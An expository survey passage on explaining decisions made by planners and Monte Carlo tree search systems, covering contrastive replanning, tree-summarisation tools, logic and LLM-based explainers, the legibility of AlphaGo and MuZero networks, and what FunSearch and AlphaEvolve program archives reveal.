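Rerunning the planner with B forced shows what plan it finds under that constraint, not what happened in the original search. That search may never have reached B, or it may have dropped B because of a misleading heuristic value. In either case, "A, because B would take 15 minutes" can be true of the two plans without explaining why the planner chose A. Krarup and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations can't directly address questions about the planning process.

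A saved search tree is better evidence on that point because it shows whether the planner examined B and how far it got. This matters most when the rerun finds a better plan. The user then knows the planner missed it, but a programmer who wants to fix the planner needs to see where the search went wrong.

Rerunning a search can fill gaps in its tree. In the earlier Monte Carlo example, move C received only 3 of 100 simulations. Forcing C and running another 100 would give a much better estimate of its value, but that estimate played no part in the choice of A and would still depend on the network's leaf evaluations. A planner's costs are more reliable because anyone can check them by adding up the costs of the actions.

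Fox and colleagues note that most planners make each choice by a deterministic, repeatable rule. But adding a constraint changes the problem, and Krarup and colleagues warn that this can make the planner explore its options in a different order for reasons as trivial as how the program stores its list of actions. Some of the difference between the plans made with and without the constraint may therefore have nothing to do with B.

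Time limits make this worse, because a planner that keeps improving its plan until three minutes are up will get further on an idle computer than on a busy one. A planner that makes random choices can also return a different plan each time. A fair test would rerun the original problem alongside the restricted one, limit both by search steps instead of seconds, and use the same random seed for both.

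All of these methods also need a model that people can read and have reason to trust. Cashmore and colleagues check each new plan against the original model, but they assume that model is correct. A model that an agent has learned from experience may be unreadable or unreliable. MuZero's internal states can't be read as board positions, so they provide no list of facts to compare with the user's beliefs. The Tug of War agent's states are readable, but its model sometimes predicts that a damaged base will regain health. Forcing a different purchase and searching again would produce a comparison based on the same faulty predictions. Baier and colleagues report that researchers have done very little to bring model reconciliation to reinforcement learning, where agents learn from experience, although users can misunderstand those agents' tasks just as easily.

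## The view that the tree is evidence to be translated

Some researchers take a middle position. They accept that a search tree holds evidence about a decision but doubt that people can read it, so they write programs that find the relevant branches and turn them into answers. In *Explainable Search*, Baier and Kaisers call the large search tree an underappreciated "black box", made up of states, actions and rewards rather than the neurons and weights of a neural network.

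They also think a planning model can't replace the tree. Baier and Kaisers (2020), in *Towards Explainable MCTS*, point out that MCTS usually has to stop before it can be sure of the best action, and that two runs on the same problem may build different trees and choose different actions. Explaining a choice therefore requires some account of what was examined in the run that produced it.

### Choosing and summarizing branches

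Their method starts with tree simplification, which selects the few nodes and edges that matter for the question. For "why A rather than B?", the smallest useful selection is the current situation, A, B and the situations they lead to. Subtree summarization then condenses what the search found below each selected node. Developers list good and bad scenarios that users would recognize, such as losing a certain piece, and the program calculates the share of simulations below a node that reached each one.

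Suppose the game in the earlier Monte Carlo example is chess, and one of the bad scenarios is losing the bishop. If that happens in 9 of the 72 simulations through A and 10 of the 25 through B, the program can answer that it lost the bishop in 40% of the simulations through B and 12.5% of those through A.

These shares are not the chances of losing the bishop in a real game. The search spends most of its simulations on moves it rates highly, and in a system like AlphaGo Zero each simulation stops at the first new position, so a loss one move later isn't counted. The bishop also may not be the reason for the choice, because the network that guided the search may have given B a low rating for something that isn't on the developers' list.

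### Why, why not and what if

Baier and Kaisers implemented their method for Connect Four and Breakthrough, a game in which players race to get a piece across the board. The command "explain decision" lets users ask "why this move?". It shows the principal variation with the main alternatives at each step, describes the general situation, and compares the chosen move with all the others taken together. In Connect Four, the description includes a heatmap of the squares most closely associated with winning.

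The "why not" command takes a move from the user. It shows the principal variation next to the line the search expected after the user's move, then compares how often each move led to the listed scenarios. It can go into more detail because it covers only two moves.

For "what if?" questions, "explore" lets the user move through the finished tree. The user types "if" and a move to go one step down, and can ask the other two questions at any node. Answers near the leaves depend on a few simulations, so the user also sees where the search gathered little evidence.

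All three commands only read the stored tree, but others change the search. "Think about" runs extra simulations on a move the user names. "Expect response" repeats the search assuming that the opponent always answers a given move in a given way, much as planning researchers rerun a planner with a forced action. Baier and Kaisers left user studies of all these commands to later work.

### When the search barely examined a move

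A summary of C would be almost meaningless because, with three simulations, a scenario can only have a share of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. Baier and Kaisers want explanations to mention such gaps. Their sample wording explains that the program has thought less about one action because it seemed less promising, and adds, "My uncertainty is therefore higher here."

Their text templates also use confidence intervals to sort moves into those that could be equally good, are probably worse or are definitely worse. Suppose the leaf evaluations below each move have a standard deviation of 0.2. Dividing this by the square root of each move's visit count gives a standard error of about 0.02 for A's mean, 0.04 for B's and 0.12 for C's. B's mean is 0.10 below A's, about twice the standard error of the difference, so B is probably worse. C's mean is 0.05 below A's, less than half the standard error of that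 difference, so C could easily be as good as A. These intervals are a rough guide, because the simulations aren't independent and a systematic error in the network could affect them all.

The phrase "seemed less promising" would still mislead readers about C. They would probably conclude that the search had tried C and got poor results, when C's mean was higher than B's. A better answer would be: "The search examined C only three times because the network gave it a prior of 5%. Its average value is 0.55, compared with 0.60 for A, but three visits are too few to tell which is better."

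Game programmers faced the same problem when they drew search results on the board. *Visualisations of Candidate Moves in Game Tree Search* (2019), a web page that collects such displays, describes how Magnus Persson's Go program Valkyria marked each candidate move with a circle. Persson left out win rates, partly because they are unreliable for moves the program has hardly searched. He first made each circle's size proportional to the number of visits, but only the most-searched moves were visible, so he switched to a logarithmic scale. In the page's example, the largest circle stands for 1,578 visits and the smallest for 9, but the smallest has about 30% of the largest one's radius. Someone who didn't know the scale was logarithmic would greatly overestimate how much the program had searched the minor moves.

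### Questions as logical formulas

An, Baier and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic*, translate questions into formulas that a program can check against the tree. Their planner works for a shared-ride service. When a passenger requests a trip, MCTS simulates possible future requests and recommends a vehicle. A dispatcher who wants to question the recommendation goes through these steps:

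1. The dispatcher picks a question template and fills in the gaps, for example "is it expected that [passenger 1] will be [dropped off] [late]?"
2. The program puts the chosen details into a matching formula.
3. It checks the formula at the nodes of the tree and records each violation and its size, such as the number of minutes late.
4. It inserts the results into an answer template.

The formulas use computation tree logic, a language for statements about branching futures. AG(p) means that p holds in every situation on every branch, and EF(p) means that at least one branch reaches a situation where p holds. The formula for arriving on time is

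AG(t_est ≤ t_d + t_a)

where t_est is the estimated drop-off time, t_d the requested time and t_a the delay the service allows.

In the sample answer, the planner has simulated about 150 future scenarios, and the vehicle misses the requested time in about 10% of cases. When it is late, the delay averages 23 minutes and ranges from 19 to 27, mainly because the vehicle has about four other stops to make first. If every other arrival counts as zero delay, the average over all cases is about 2.3 minutes, so a dispatcher who reads only the 23-minute figure will think the plan is much worse than it is.

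The example also shows why a yes-or-no check isn't enough. An and colleagues translate the question about late arrival into two formulas. One is true only if the passenger is late in every future, and the other only if the passenger is on time in every future. When the passenger is late in 10% of cases, both are false, so answering the question takes the percentage.

"Every future" also means only every future in the tree. The statement "the bishop is never lost" would be true of move C if none of its three simulations lost the bishop, but three simulations would be very little evidence about the move.

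To answer "why not this other vehicle?", the program first checks whether the alternative breaks a hard constraint, such as the number of seats. If it doesn't, the program compares how well the two vehicles do. One sample answer gives the recommended vehicle a score of 192 and the alternative 35, and attributes the gap to the recommended vehicle being able to serve more trips and being more punctual. This partly answers Fox and colleagues' objection to unexplained scores, since a dispatcher cares about trips and punctuality.

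People have to write much of this system by hand, including the question templates, the formulas, the variables, the limits for what counts as late and the wording of the answers. Adapting it from buses to warehouse robots would require redoing most of that work.

### Adding a language model

An, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS*, replaced the fixed question templates with a language model so that users could ask questions in their own words. The model assigns each question about a decision to one of 26 types and writes a logical statement by following examples for that type. Ordinary code then collects the evidence, which may be a value from a single node, an average over several nodes, or a comparison of two branches. A language model turns the results into a paragraph.

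The researchers tested the system on 620 questions, each asked three times. One measure was FactCC, an automatic check of whether a text is consistent with a reference text. On the first attempt, the share of answers that passed rose from 26% for Llama 3.1 alone to 68% for the same model inside the system, and from 42% to 72% for the GPT version. These gains don't show how much the logic contributed, because the system also gave the model a short list of the relevant numbers.

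*LogiEx* (2026) develops the same approach and lets users specify conditions that trigger a new search. A dispatcher could ask whether the recommended vehicle would still be best in heavy traffic. If the original search covered only normal traffic, its tree doesn't contain the answer.

Some hybrid systems use a solver instead of a search tree. Vasileiou and Yeoh's *TRACE-CS* answers "why A rather than B?" questions about course schedules. A logic solver works out the explanation, and a language model puts it into sentences. In all of these systems, the language model can still introduce an error by changing a number or a comparison while rewriting.

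### Cars and robots

Gyevnar, Tamborski and colleagues (2022) use probability instead of logic to extract an answer from the tree. Their paper, *A Human-Centric Method for Generating Causal Explanations in Natural Language*, turns the tree of a self-driving car's planner into a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities. The network connects the likely goals of other vehicles, the car's possible manoeuvres, and their effects on travel time, comfort and safety. In one example, when a passenger asks why the car changed lanes instead of driving straight on, the system answers that going straight would probably have been slower because the vehicle in front was likely to change lanes and turn off.

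The probabilities come from one recorded run. For each manoeuvre, the system divides the number of times the search selected it by the total number of selections in that situation. It estimates quantities such as travel time from the simulations' mean and variance. The calculation is manageable because the trees are usually no more than four manoeuvres deep. But if the search tried a manoeuvre only once or twice, the system has hardly any data to estimate a variance, and an answer about that manoeuvre could be as unreliable as one about C.

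*Identification of Unexpected Decisions in Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning* (Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli, 2020) analyses many decisions at once. It avoids contrastive questions because a planner may not have the information to answer them while it is running. An expert writes a rule with an unknown value, such as "the robot moves fast when the path is clear with probability at least x", and a solver finds the x that fits as many recorded decisions as possible. The program then flags decisions that break the rule. This can uncover errors without access to the trees, but the rule describes how the robot tends to behave and doesn't explain why it chose a speed on one occasion.

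### Extra statistics for unfamiliar games

Most of these systems depend on someone who knows the domain well enough to list scenarios or write formulas. Kowalski, Winands and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements*, wanted explanations for games that nobody has analysed. They built an agent for Ludii, a system with more than 1,400 games, and drew on statistics that common add-ons to MCTS already collect:

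| Add-on | What it records | What an explanation can use it for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MAST | A move's average result in all simulations, whatever the position | Whether the move is good in general |
| NST | The average result of short sequences of moves | Whether the move is a good reply to the last one |
| GRAVE | A move's average result when someone plays it at any later point in a simulation | Whether this average swayed the search |
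| Score bounds | The best and worst results still possible | Whether a win or loss is certain |

In one Breakthrough position, the agent chose a move with an estimated 87% chance of winning. Three other moves had clearly better general averages, but the chosen move was by far the best according to the statistics on replies. A learner can therefore see from the explanation that a usually mediocre move was strong in this position. In another Breakthrough position, the score bounds showed, without relying on an estimate, that the chosen move would win by force in two turns.

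The explanation generated for a position in Gomoku, or five in a row, was much worse. The agent had 221 legal moves and ran 4,671 simulations, 1,111 of them through the move it chose. The generated text gives that move a 54.91% chance of winning and 95 other moves a higher chance. The stated gap to the best of them is 45.09 percentage points, which would make that alternative a certain win. The text also describes 89 moves as highly likely wins and 84 as highly likely losses, although it calls the position balanced.

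The likely cause is a lack of data. The other 220 moves averaged about 16 simulations each, and many must have had far fewer. A move that wins its only simulation has a win rate of 100%. The text attributes the choice to the alternatives' slightly lower GRAVE averages, which may well have influenced the search, but it doesn't mention that the win rates are unreliable. Persson avoided this problem by leaving win rates out.

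### A language model as narrator

Lu and colleagues drop the formulas and have a language model explain the stored tree directly. When a user asks a question, Llama 3.3, a model from 2024, identifies its type and the situation, action or path it concerns. Rules, with a person involved, determine whether the tree holds enough evidence. If it doesn't, the planner runs more simulations from the relevant node. The language model then writes an answer from the visit counts, values and estimated risks.

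They tested the system on FrozenLake, a small grid world in which an agent has to cross slippery ice without falling into a hole. The ice sometimes carries the agent in a direction it didn't choose. The researchers wrote 21 questions and marked the correct result for each component:

| Task | Correct |
| --- | --- |
| Identify the type of question | 18 of 21 |
| Identify the situation | 20 of 21 |
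| Identify the action | 15 of 21 |
| Identify the path | 19 of 21 |
| Decide whether the tree has enough evidence | 21 of 21 |
| Write an explanation that passes every keyword check | 15 of 21 |

The weakest component matters most for questions about rejected actions. If the model misidentifies the action, the system may look up the wrong branch or spend its extra simulations there. Lu and colleagues didn't test the expansion step separately. The pass rate was 71%, but with only 21 questions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 86%. Newer language models would probably do better, but the researchers would need a stricter test to find out.

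The keyword checks look only for a mention of the agent's action, the action the user asked about and some evidence about risk. The paper's own sample answer shows how much this can miss. The user asks why the agent chose Left, and the answer gives these figures:

| Action | Average value | Risk in the explanation | Risk in the data listed below it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left | −0.733 | not given | 58.4% |
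| Down | −0.789 | 34.1% | 78.4% |
| Right | −0.761 | 60.0% | 60.0% |

According to the explanation, the agent rejected Down partly because of its high risk. That reason holds if the risk is 78.4%, but not if it is 34.1%, which would make Down much safer than Left. A reader can't tell which figure is correct without going back to the tree. The explanation would still pass all the checks, because it names the right actions and discusses risk.

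Lu and colleagues criticize this answer for being long and for leaving out other available actions without explanation, but they don't mention the contradiction. A better check would look up every number in the tree and recalculate every comparison. This would catch whichever of "34.1%" and "78.4%" was wrong and show whether Left had the lower risk.

Even correct risk figures wouldn't prove that risk decided the choice. The answer also says the agent chose Left because Left had the highest average value, but many MCTS programs choose the most-visited action instead. The reader would need the agent's code or documentation to find out which rule it followed. Checking the choice by visits would also require the counts for the other actions, and the answer gives only the count for Left, which was 363.

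### Evidence from after the decision

Lu and colleagues expand the tree so that the system won't base an explanation on incomplete evidence. The expanded tree helps a user who wants to know whether another action would have been better, but it can mislead someone investigating why the program acted as it did, because the program chose its action using the incomplete evidence.

Suppose that after the program has played A, the system runs another 100 simulations through C, and C's mean falls from 0.55 to 0.40. The system can then truthfully report that C looks worse than A, but it would be false to say that the program rejected C because C was worth only 0.40.

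If the mean rises to 0.66 instead, the user has probably found a better move, but that doesn't show that the search was badly designed. In *Explainable Search*, Baier and Kaisers warn about hindsight bias (seeing a result as predictable once it is known) and outcome bias (judging a decision by how it turned out). With only 100 simulations available, giving most of them to A may have been reasonable.

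Expansion can also damage the original record. If the system adds the new visits to the saved tree, the counts become 72 for A, 25 for B and 103 for C. An auditor who checks the choice by comparing visits would conclude that the program should have played C. It is safest to keep the original tree unchanged and store the new simulations separately. An and colleagues' 2024 method puts the expansion in a new tree. In its sample answer, the system tells the dispatcher that it has looked at 74 situations it had not considered before, and that in 84% of them the passenger might arrive about 33 minutes early.

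If a user types "think about C" before the program has committed to a move, the extra simulations can change the choice, so an audit trail should include them and the user's request. The same simulations run after the move are a new investigation, since they could not have affected the choice.

Sometimes a helpful answer requires a new investigation. Baier and Kaisers describe a chess student who wonders why the program didn't capture the queen. The search, guided by chess knowledge, may have skipped the capture because it leads to an obviously bad exchange. Extra simulations can show the student what goes wrong.

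## The view that the reasons lie in the learned parts

A program can translate a search tree accurately and still miss the main reasons for a decision, because the tree may not contain them. Sceptics think this is usually the case with AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero. In these systems, neural networks supply the priors, which guide what the search examines, and the leaf evaluations, which largely determine which move it selects.

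Jan Kulveit made this argument about AlphaGo in *Limits to legibility*, a forum post from 2022. Kulveit calls tree search "naturally legible", since its argument is a sequence of board positions, but calls the network "mostly illegible". The network's output is something like a feeling about how promising a position is. It depends on a huge number of past games, and explaining how any of them shaped it is extremely hard. AlphaGo could therefore present part of its reasoning, "but not the most important part".

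In the earlier Monte Carlo example, move A's value of 0.60 is the average of 72 network outputs. The tree shows which positions went into the average, but not why they are good.

### What a low prior does

Move C had a prior of 0.05 and got 3 of the 100 simulations. Suppose C was the best move, and the evaluations below it would have averaged 0.65, against 0.60 for A and 0.50 for B. With those means, the selection formula gives A about 61 visits, B 24 and C 15, so the program still plays A. If B and C swap priors and nothing else changes, C gets about 60 visits, A 39 and B 1, and the program plays C. The priors alone can therefore change the decision.

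More search would eventually correct the mistake. With its original prior of 0.05, C would overtake A after roughly 430 simulations. A much lower prior can keep a move out of the tree. If C's prior were 1 in 10,000 and the program assigned unvisited moves a value of 0.50, it would first visit C after about a million simulations.

Priors also affect which moves the search tries deeper in the tree, including the opponent's replies. If the reply that refutes A has a low prior, all 72 simulations may miss it, and A's mean will be too high. A reader who finds no refutation in the tree can't tell whether none exists or the search didn't reach it.

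In AlphaGo Zero, a single network produces both the priors and the leaf evaluations. A blind spot in that network could affect both, so the evaluations are not an independent check on the priors. The two can still disagree, as they do about C, which has a low prior and a fairly good value. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) reports this kind of misalignment in AlphaZero. In its experiments, training produced a policy network that was good enough for the search to play well with it, but not optimal.

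### Strength with and without search

Removing the search is one way to test whether the network is "the most important part". Without it, AlphaGo Zero's rating falls from 5,185 to 3,055. By the usual Elo formula, a player 2,130 points weaker would win about one game in 200,000.

The network is still strong by human standards. A commenter in the forum thread *Is AlphaZero any good without the tree search* points out that it was only about 100 points below the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0. Similarly, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) rates one KataGo network at about 2,738 without search, the level of a weak professional. With 8 simulations per move the rating rises to about 3,063, and with 512 it reaches 4,500, more than 600 points above the best human player.

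Search without a strong network does much worse than the full program. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) reports that CrazyStone, the best Go program before AlphaGo, was rated slightly below 2,000. The full AlphaGo Zero program was more than 3,000 points above CrazyStone, while adding search to AlphaGo Zero's network gained about 2,100 points. The comparison is rough because the two programs' searches also differed in other ways. It gives Kulveit some support, but it also shows that the network's judgement alone can't account for how the full program plays.

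The two parts are also hard to separate because the network learns from search. During training, AlphaGo Zero adjusts its priors to match the visit counts from its own searches. Part of what now looks like intuition came from many explicit trees, whose results were compressed into one set of weights during training.

### Move 37

The best-known example is move 37 in the second game of AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. AlphaGo placed a stone farther from the edge than players normally would, and professional commentators at first thought the move was a mistake.

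Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page gives the move a "1 in 10,000 chance of being used". In Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo*, Fan Hui explains that this number was AlphaGo's estimate of how likely a player was to choose the move. It is therefore a prior, not a chance of winning. AlphaGo's priors came from a network trained on human games, which its designers preferred to a version improved through self-play.

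According to the prior, a human expert would almost never play move 37. AlphaGo played it, so something must have outweighed the prior, probably the leaf evaluations. An observer would need the visit counts and mean values for move 37 and its main alternatives to see how this happened.

Even those numbers wouldn't explain why the resulting positions were good. The blog post *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* argues that AlphaGo must have learned the value of the move during self-play, and could have missed it if its training games had gone differently. If so, an explanation of the evaluation would have to include those training games, which are not in the tree.

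In the forum thread *What was so great about Move 37*, KataGo's main developer says that the likely continuations are easy to see, but that it is hard to judge whether the resulting shapes will be useful over the next 50 to 100 moves. The developer says neither people nor programs could work that out by brute force, and doubts that anyone could give a real explanation in words.

Hassabis (2026) says in *From games to biology and beyond* that a hundred or so moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win. This describes how the game went, but it can't faithfully explain why AlphaGo put the stone there, because AlphaGo could have examined only a tiny fraction of the ways the next hundred moves might go.

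A recent KataGo network gives move 37 a prior of about 25%, some 2,500 times AlphaGo's figure, so the move would look like an ordinary candidate in KataGo's records. A prior therefore depends as much on the network's training as on the move. The developer adds that modern programs' evaluations barely change around the move and that AlphaGo had other options about as good, which casts doubt on DeepMind's description of the move as pivotal.

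According to the developer, Go networks often propose good moves "on instinct", and the search filters out the ones that lead to tactical blunders. If that is right, the search tree should be useful for explaining why a program rejected a tempting move that loses a group of stones, but much less useful for explaining why it preferred one quiet move to another.

### MuZero's unreadable nodes

With AlphaGo and AlphaZero, a reader can at least see the positions that the network scored. MuZero is harder because it doesn't use the rules of the game to work out what each move leads to. Its search uses three learned functions:

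1. A representation function turns the current board or screen into a vector, a list of numbers.
2. A dynamics function takes a vector and a possible action, and outputs the next vector and a predicted reward.
3. A prediction function takes a vector and outputs priors and a value.

These functions are trained only to predict rewards, values and the actions the search chooses. The vectors may leave out anything that doesn't help with these predictions. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the agent can in effect invent its own rules, as long as they lead to accurate planning.

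*Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) shows how much MuZero's learned space of situations can differ from the true one. In MountainCar, a simple task in which a car has to get up a hill, MuZero strongly warped the space, grouping situations together when one soon leads to another. In the true space, situations with low and high values are often neighbours.

In a board game, a reader can partly get around the problem by playing the tree's moves on a real board to see the position they lead to. But the network evaluated its own vector, which may no longer record where some of the stones are. An explanation based on the real board could therefore include a reason that had no effect on the value.

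In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) tried to make the vectors readable by training MuZero together with a decoder, an extra network that turns each vector back into a picture of the board or screen. In 9 × 9 Go and Gomoku, the pictures were accurate for the first few moves of lookahead and blurry after 20. The pictures were worse in three Atari games, especially for small moving objects such as the ball in Breakout. Adding the decoder didn't make MuZero weaker at the board games.

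The researchers then drew part of a search tree for Gomoku that included some impossible positions. In one, a player had put a stone on an occupied point. In another, White completed a row of five after Black had already won. The decoded pictures of such nodes were blurry, but the second node's value still correctly favoured Black. Values generally stayed accurate for about ten moves beyond the end of the game.

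Guei and colleagues found that averaging reduces the effect of MuZero's errors, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out. This helps its play but makes its choices harder to explain, because the impossible nodes contributed to the visit counts and means. Removing them to make the tree readable would also remove part of what determined the choice.

These results show that MuZero's trees can sometimes be read. But the decoder was part of the training, which pushed the vectors to keep information about the board. Ordinary MuZero training lacks this pressure, and if the vectors have dropped a detail, no decoder added later can recover it from them.

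### The dispute over legibility

Kulveit's post is mainly about human reasoning and uses AlphaGo as a model for experts who rely on trained intuition. Kulveit warns against demanding explanations from such a system. AlphaGo could easily search for a few lines of play that agree with its network's evaluation and present them as the reason. A reader might be persuaded but would still understand the evaluation only superficially.

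Programs that summarize trees risk picking only the evidence that supports the evaluation. They can reduce this risk by choosing branches according to a fixed rule, such as showing the most-visited reply at each step, and by including strong lines that count against the evaluation. These measures wouldn't explain the evaluation itself.

One commenter replied that trees and networks differ less than they seem to, because a tree is a huge collection of board states, a network is a huge list of arithmetic, and nobody can read all of either. Kulveit answered that a tree breaks down into readable sequences and people can prune it to a manageable size, while a network doesn't break down this way. Kulveit's argument is stronger, because a single line of play is meaningful on its own, while a single multiplication from the middle of a network usually isn't.

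Kulveit also argues that a demand for legibility makes a player weaker. He says a Go master who played only the moves that are easiest to justify would lose more games, and AlphaGo would get worse if it used much more of its computation for tree search and less for the network. The second claim needs qualifying, because in AlphaZero each new position in the search also requires a network evaluation, so more search means more use of the network. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero gets stronger with more thinking time. The paper also shows that a footnote in Kulveit's post, which says AlphaZero's policy network doesn't use tree search when playing, is misleading, since AlphaZero did search in its matches, with a minute per move.

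Two other commenters described ways to learn more from a game program. One, a chess player, explores puzzle solutions with an engine until it is clear why another move fails. The commenter suggested that AlphaGo could likewise prompt a person with "what would you play instead?" and play on from there. The person would have to work out the general lesson. The other commenter objected that the post ignores KataGo, which shows players the expected value of the board as well as the best move.

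### Getting behind the evaluation

The chess player's method extends a line until the point is obvious. If A scores 0.60 and B scores 0.50, the program plays on from both until, say, B loses a bishop. A person can then judge the result without trusting the network. This works well for tactics, but for a move like move 37, the program might have to play a hundred more moves, and the reader could reasonably object that either side might have played differently at any of them.

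Another option is to split the value into named outcomes, as the Tug of War agent does with the different ways a game can end. Baier and Kaisers mention similar work that divides an expected reward into components with their own meanings. Suppose a chess network, ignoring draws, gave these separate chances:

| Move | Win by attacking the king | Win in the endgame | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
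| A | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The search can average each column separately, and the averages still add up to the total. A reader learns that the program ranked A above B because of its attack, even though B has better endgame chances. But the designers have to choose the outcomes before training, and the 0.35 is still an unexplained network output.

Researchers can also examine the evaluation network itself. *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents* (Pálsson, 2024) does this for Stockfish, a leading chess program whose search uses a small neural network to score positions. In concept probing, one of its methods, the researcher labels many positions according to whether a human concept applies, such as "White threatens checkmate", and then trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the network's internal numbers. If the probe succeeds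 on new positions, the network contains information about the concept.

That information may still have little effect on the evaluation. Pálsson found that probing results were only moderately correlated with how important a concept was to the network. A probe that detects a mating threat therefore doesn't show that the threat is why a position scored 0.60. Better evidence would come from changing the network's internal numbers so that they no longer indicate a threat and checking whether the score falls.

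In another approach in Pálsson's thesis, the search itself looks for a solution that is easy to explain. On one Sudoku board with ten moves left, the easiest path it found had a difficulty score of 33 and the hardest 342. Both paths solve the puzzle, so choosing the easier one does not reduce accuracy. In Go, however, the move that is easiest to explain may be a worse move, which is Kulveit's point about the Go master.

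### How often search overturns the first choice

How far the sceptics are right about a particular system depends partly on how often its search selects a different move from the network's first choice. Ratings don't measure this, but anyone with saved trees could calculate the overturn rate, which is the share of decisions in which the most-visited move differs from the move with the highest prior. The most-visited move is better for this comparison than the one actually played, because some programs, including MuZero, pick their action at random in proportion to the visits.

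In the original example, A had the highest prior and the most visits, so the search confirmed the network's first choice. In the version where C had a prior of 0.45 and a mean of 0.65, the search overturned the network's first choice. When a search only confirms the first choice, its tree can show that the move held up when searched, but the reason it ranked first to begin with lies in the network.

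Search can matter even when the overturn rate is low. If search changes 5% of a player's 100 moves in a game, any of the five moves it replaced could have been a losing blunder. A high rate could come from switching between moves that are almost equally good. The measure should therefore include the difference in mean value between the two moves, which in the modified example is 0.65 − 0.60 = 0.05.

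The cause of the change also matters. If the network's top-ranked move loses a piece by force, the tree contains a reason that a person can check on the board. If the move only leads to positions with slightly lower leaf evaluations, one output of the network has overridden another, and the tree explains neither.

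## Candidate archives as a history of changes

The scores in a candidate archive come from tests that anyone can repeat, and the programs are text that people can read. Each program also has a recorded parent, so a reader can compare the two and see which edit came with which change in score. This is the main argument for using candidate archives as explanations.

### Learning from an evolved program

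Ellenberg, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes*, describe a case where this worked well. They used FunSearch, a program-search system that Google DeepMind developed in 2023, and then its successor AlphaEvolve. Ellenberg also co-wrote the paper that introduced FunSearch.

Their problem was to find pairs of permutations, or orderings, of n items with the largest possible d-invariant, a number that a computer can calculate quickly for each pair. For n = 11 there are about 1.6 × 10^15 pairs, too many to check one by one. The best construction they knew gave a d-invariant of 2n − 4 for even n and 2n − 5 for odd n.

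They started with FunSearch and asked it for short code, small changes and no randomness. One run, scored only on n = 11, produced a few-line program that reached 17, which equals 2n − 5. The program also built an unrequested third permutation, which the evaluator ignored.

For n = 13, the same program reached only 13. The researchers started a new run from it, and the system soon changed one line and reached 21. The old line started a list of numbers at n/3 and the new one at n/4, both rounded down. The old line gives 3 for n = 11 and the new one gives 3 for n = 13, so the researchers tried always starting at 3. The program then appeared to give 2n − 5 for all n. The researchers got the idea of always starting at 3 by comparing the two versions, neither of which did so.

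With AlphaEvolve, they scored each program on its average result for every n from 10 to 50. The system ran overnight and evaluated 3,000 to 5,000 programs, at a cost of about $70 in language model use. It found a program whose results grow faster than any fixed multiple of n. When n is a power of two, written 2^m, the program reaches m × 2^(m−1):

| n | Earlier construction | Evolved program |
| --- | --- | --- |
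| 8 | 12 | 12 |
| 16 | 28 | 32 |
| 32 | 60 | 80 |
| 1,024 | 2,044 | 5,120 |

The program was long, and most of it did nothing useful. It included an optimization routine that the researchers believe almost never ran, and a search through many constructions that always returned the same one. The part that produced the permutations is simple when n is a power of two. It writes each number in binary and reverses the digits. For n = 8, 1 is 001, which becomes 100, or 4, and 3 is 011, which becomes 110, or 6. This gives the first permutation, 0, 4, 2, 6, 1, 5, 3, 7, and the second is the same list backwards.

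Ellenberg and colleagues call the program "highly interpretable". Within a few days they understood why it worked, and they proved that the pattern holds for every power of two. They had already found the pair for n = 8 themselves but hadn't noticed the pattern.

It probably helped that they prompted the system to look for a general construction and warned it against writing a general-purpose search. Georgiev and colleagues, by contrast, mostly had AlphaEvolve evolve search programs, which look for a good object instead of specifying how to construct one. An archive of such programs may not contain a general construction.

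### Ideas outside the winning lineage

The digit-reversing permutations already appear in the mathematics of low-discrepancy sequences, which are evenly spread sets of points. To check whether AlphaEvolve had taken them from there, Ellenberg and colleagues searched the run's logs for keywords. They found no mention of low-discrepancy sequences, but they did find references to reversing binary digits and programs that computed the same pair of permutations. None of these programs was an ancestor of the winning program.

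These programs had scored very poorly on other values of n. Only two of the 41 sizes in the test, 16 and 32, are powers of two, so a program that worked only for those sizes had a low average score. The lineage of the final program doesn't show that the same idea had come up elsewhere in the run and failed.

Some archives would have lost this evidence. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes a set-up that returns only correct, top-ranked programs to the database. That saves space and gives the system good parents to choose from, but anyone investigating where an idea came from also needs the failures. Even complete logs can't settle where it came from, because the permutations may have been in the language model's training data even if the model never named the field they come from.

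### Results that nobody has explained

Other discoveries have been much harder to learn from. FunSearch found a large cap set in eight dimensions. A cap set is a set of points with coordinates 0, 1 or 2 in which no three points are evenly spaced when the arithmetic wraps around from 2 to 0. Ellenberg and colleagues write that they still have no satisfying explanation of why the set FunSearch found is so large, and that there may not be one.

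Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint about AlphaEvolve in *ResearchEVO*. AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a faster way of multiplying matrices, the first improvement in 56 years on an algorithm by Volker Strassen. Zhao and colleagues say this result is a set of coefficients that no human can explain, and they also call AlphaEvolve's improvements to chip layouts and data-centre scheduling "black-box". They are promoting a rival system and cite no attempts to explain these results, so their claim is weak evidence that nobody can. The complaint is still plausible for the coefficients. Anyone can multiply them out to confirm that the method is correct, but that doesn't explain why so few multiplications are enough.

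Their own system evolves an algorithm and then has language models write a research paper about it. One of its results is a rule for a decoder, the program that works out which errors have occurred in a quantum computer. The decoder gives each possible error a weight, and the evolved rule multiplies this weight by 1.5 if the error is near the boundary of the device, by 1.2 if it affects the stored result, and by 1.3 if it is isolated. A fourth factor, for errors in the interior, is 1.0, so anyone who reads the rule can see that it has no effect. The rule reduced the decoder's error rate by 0.4% to 1.3% of its previous value.

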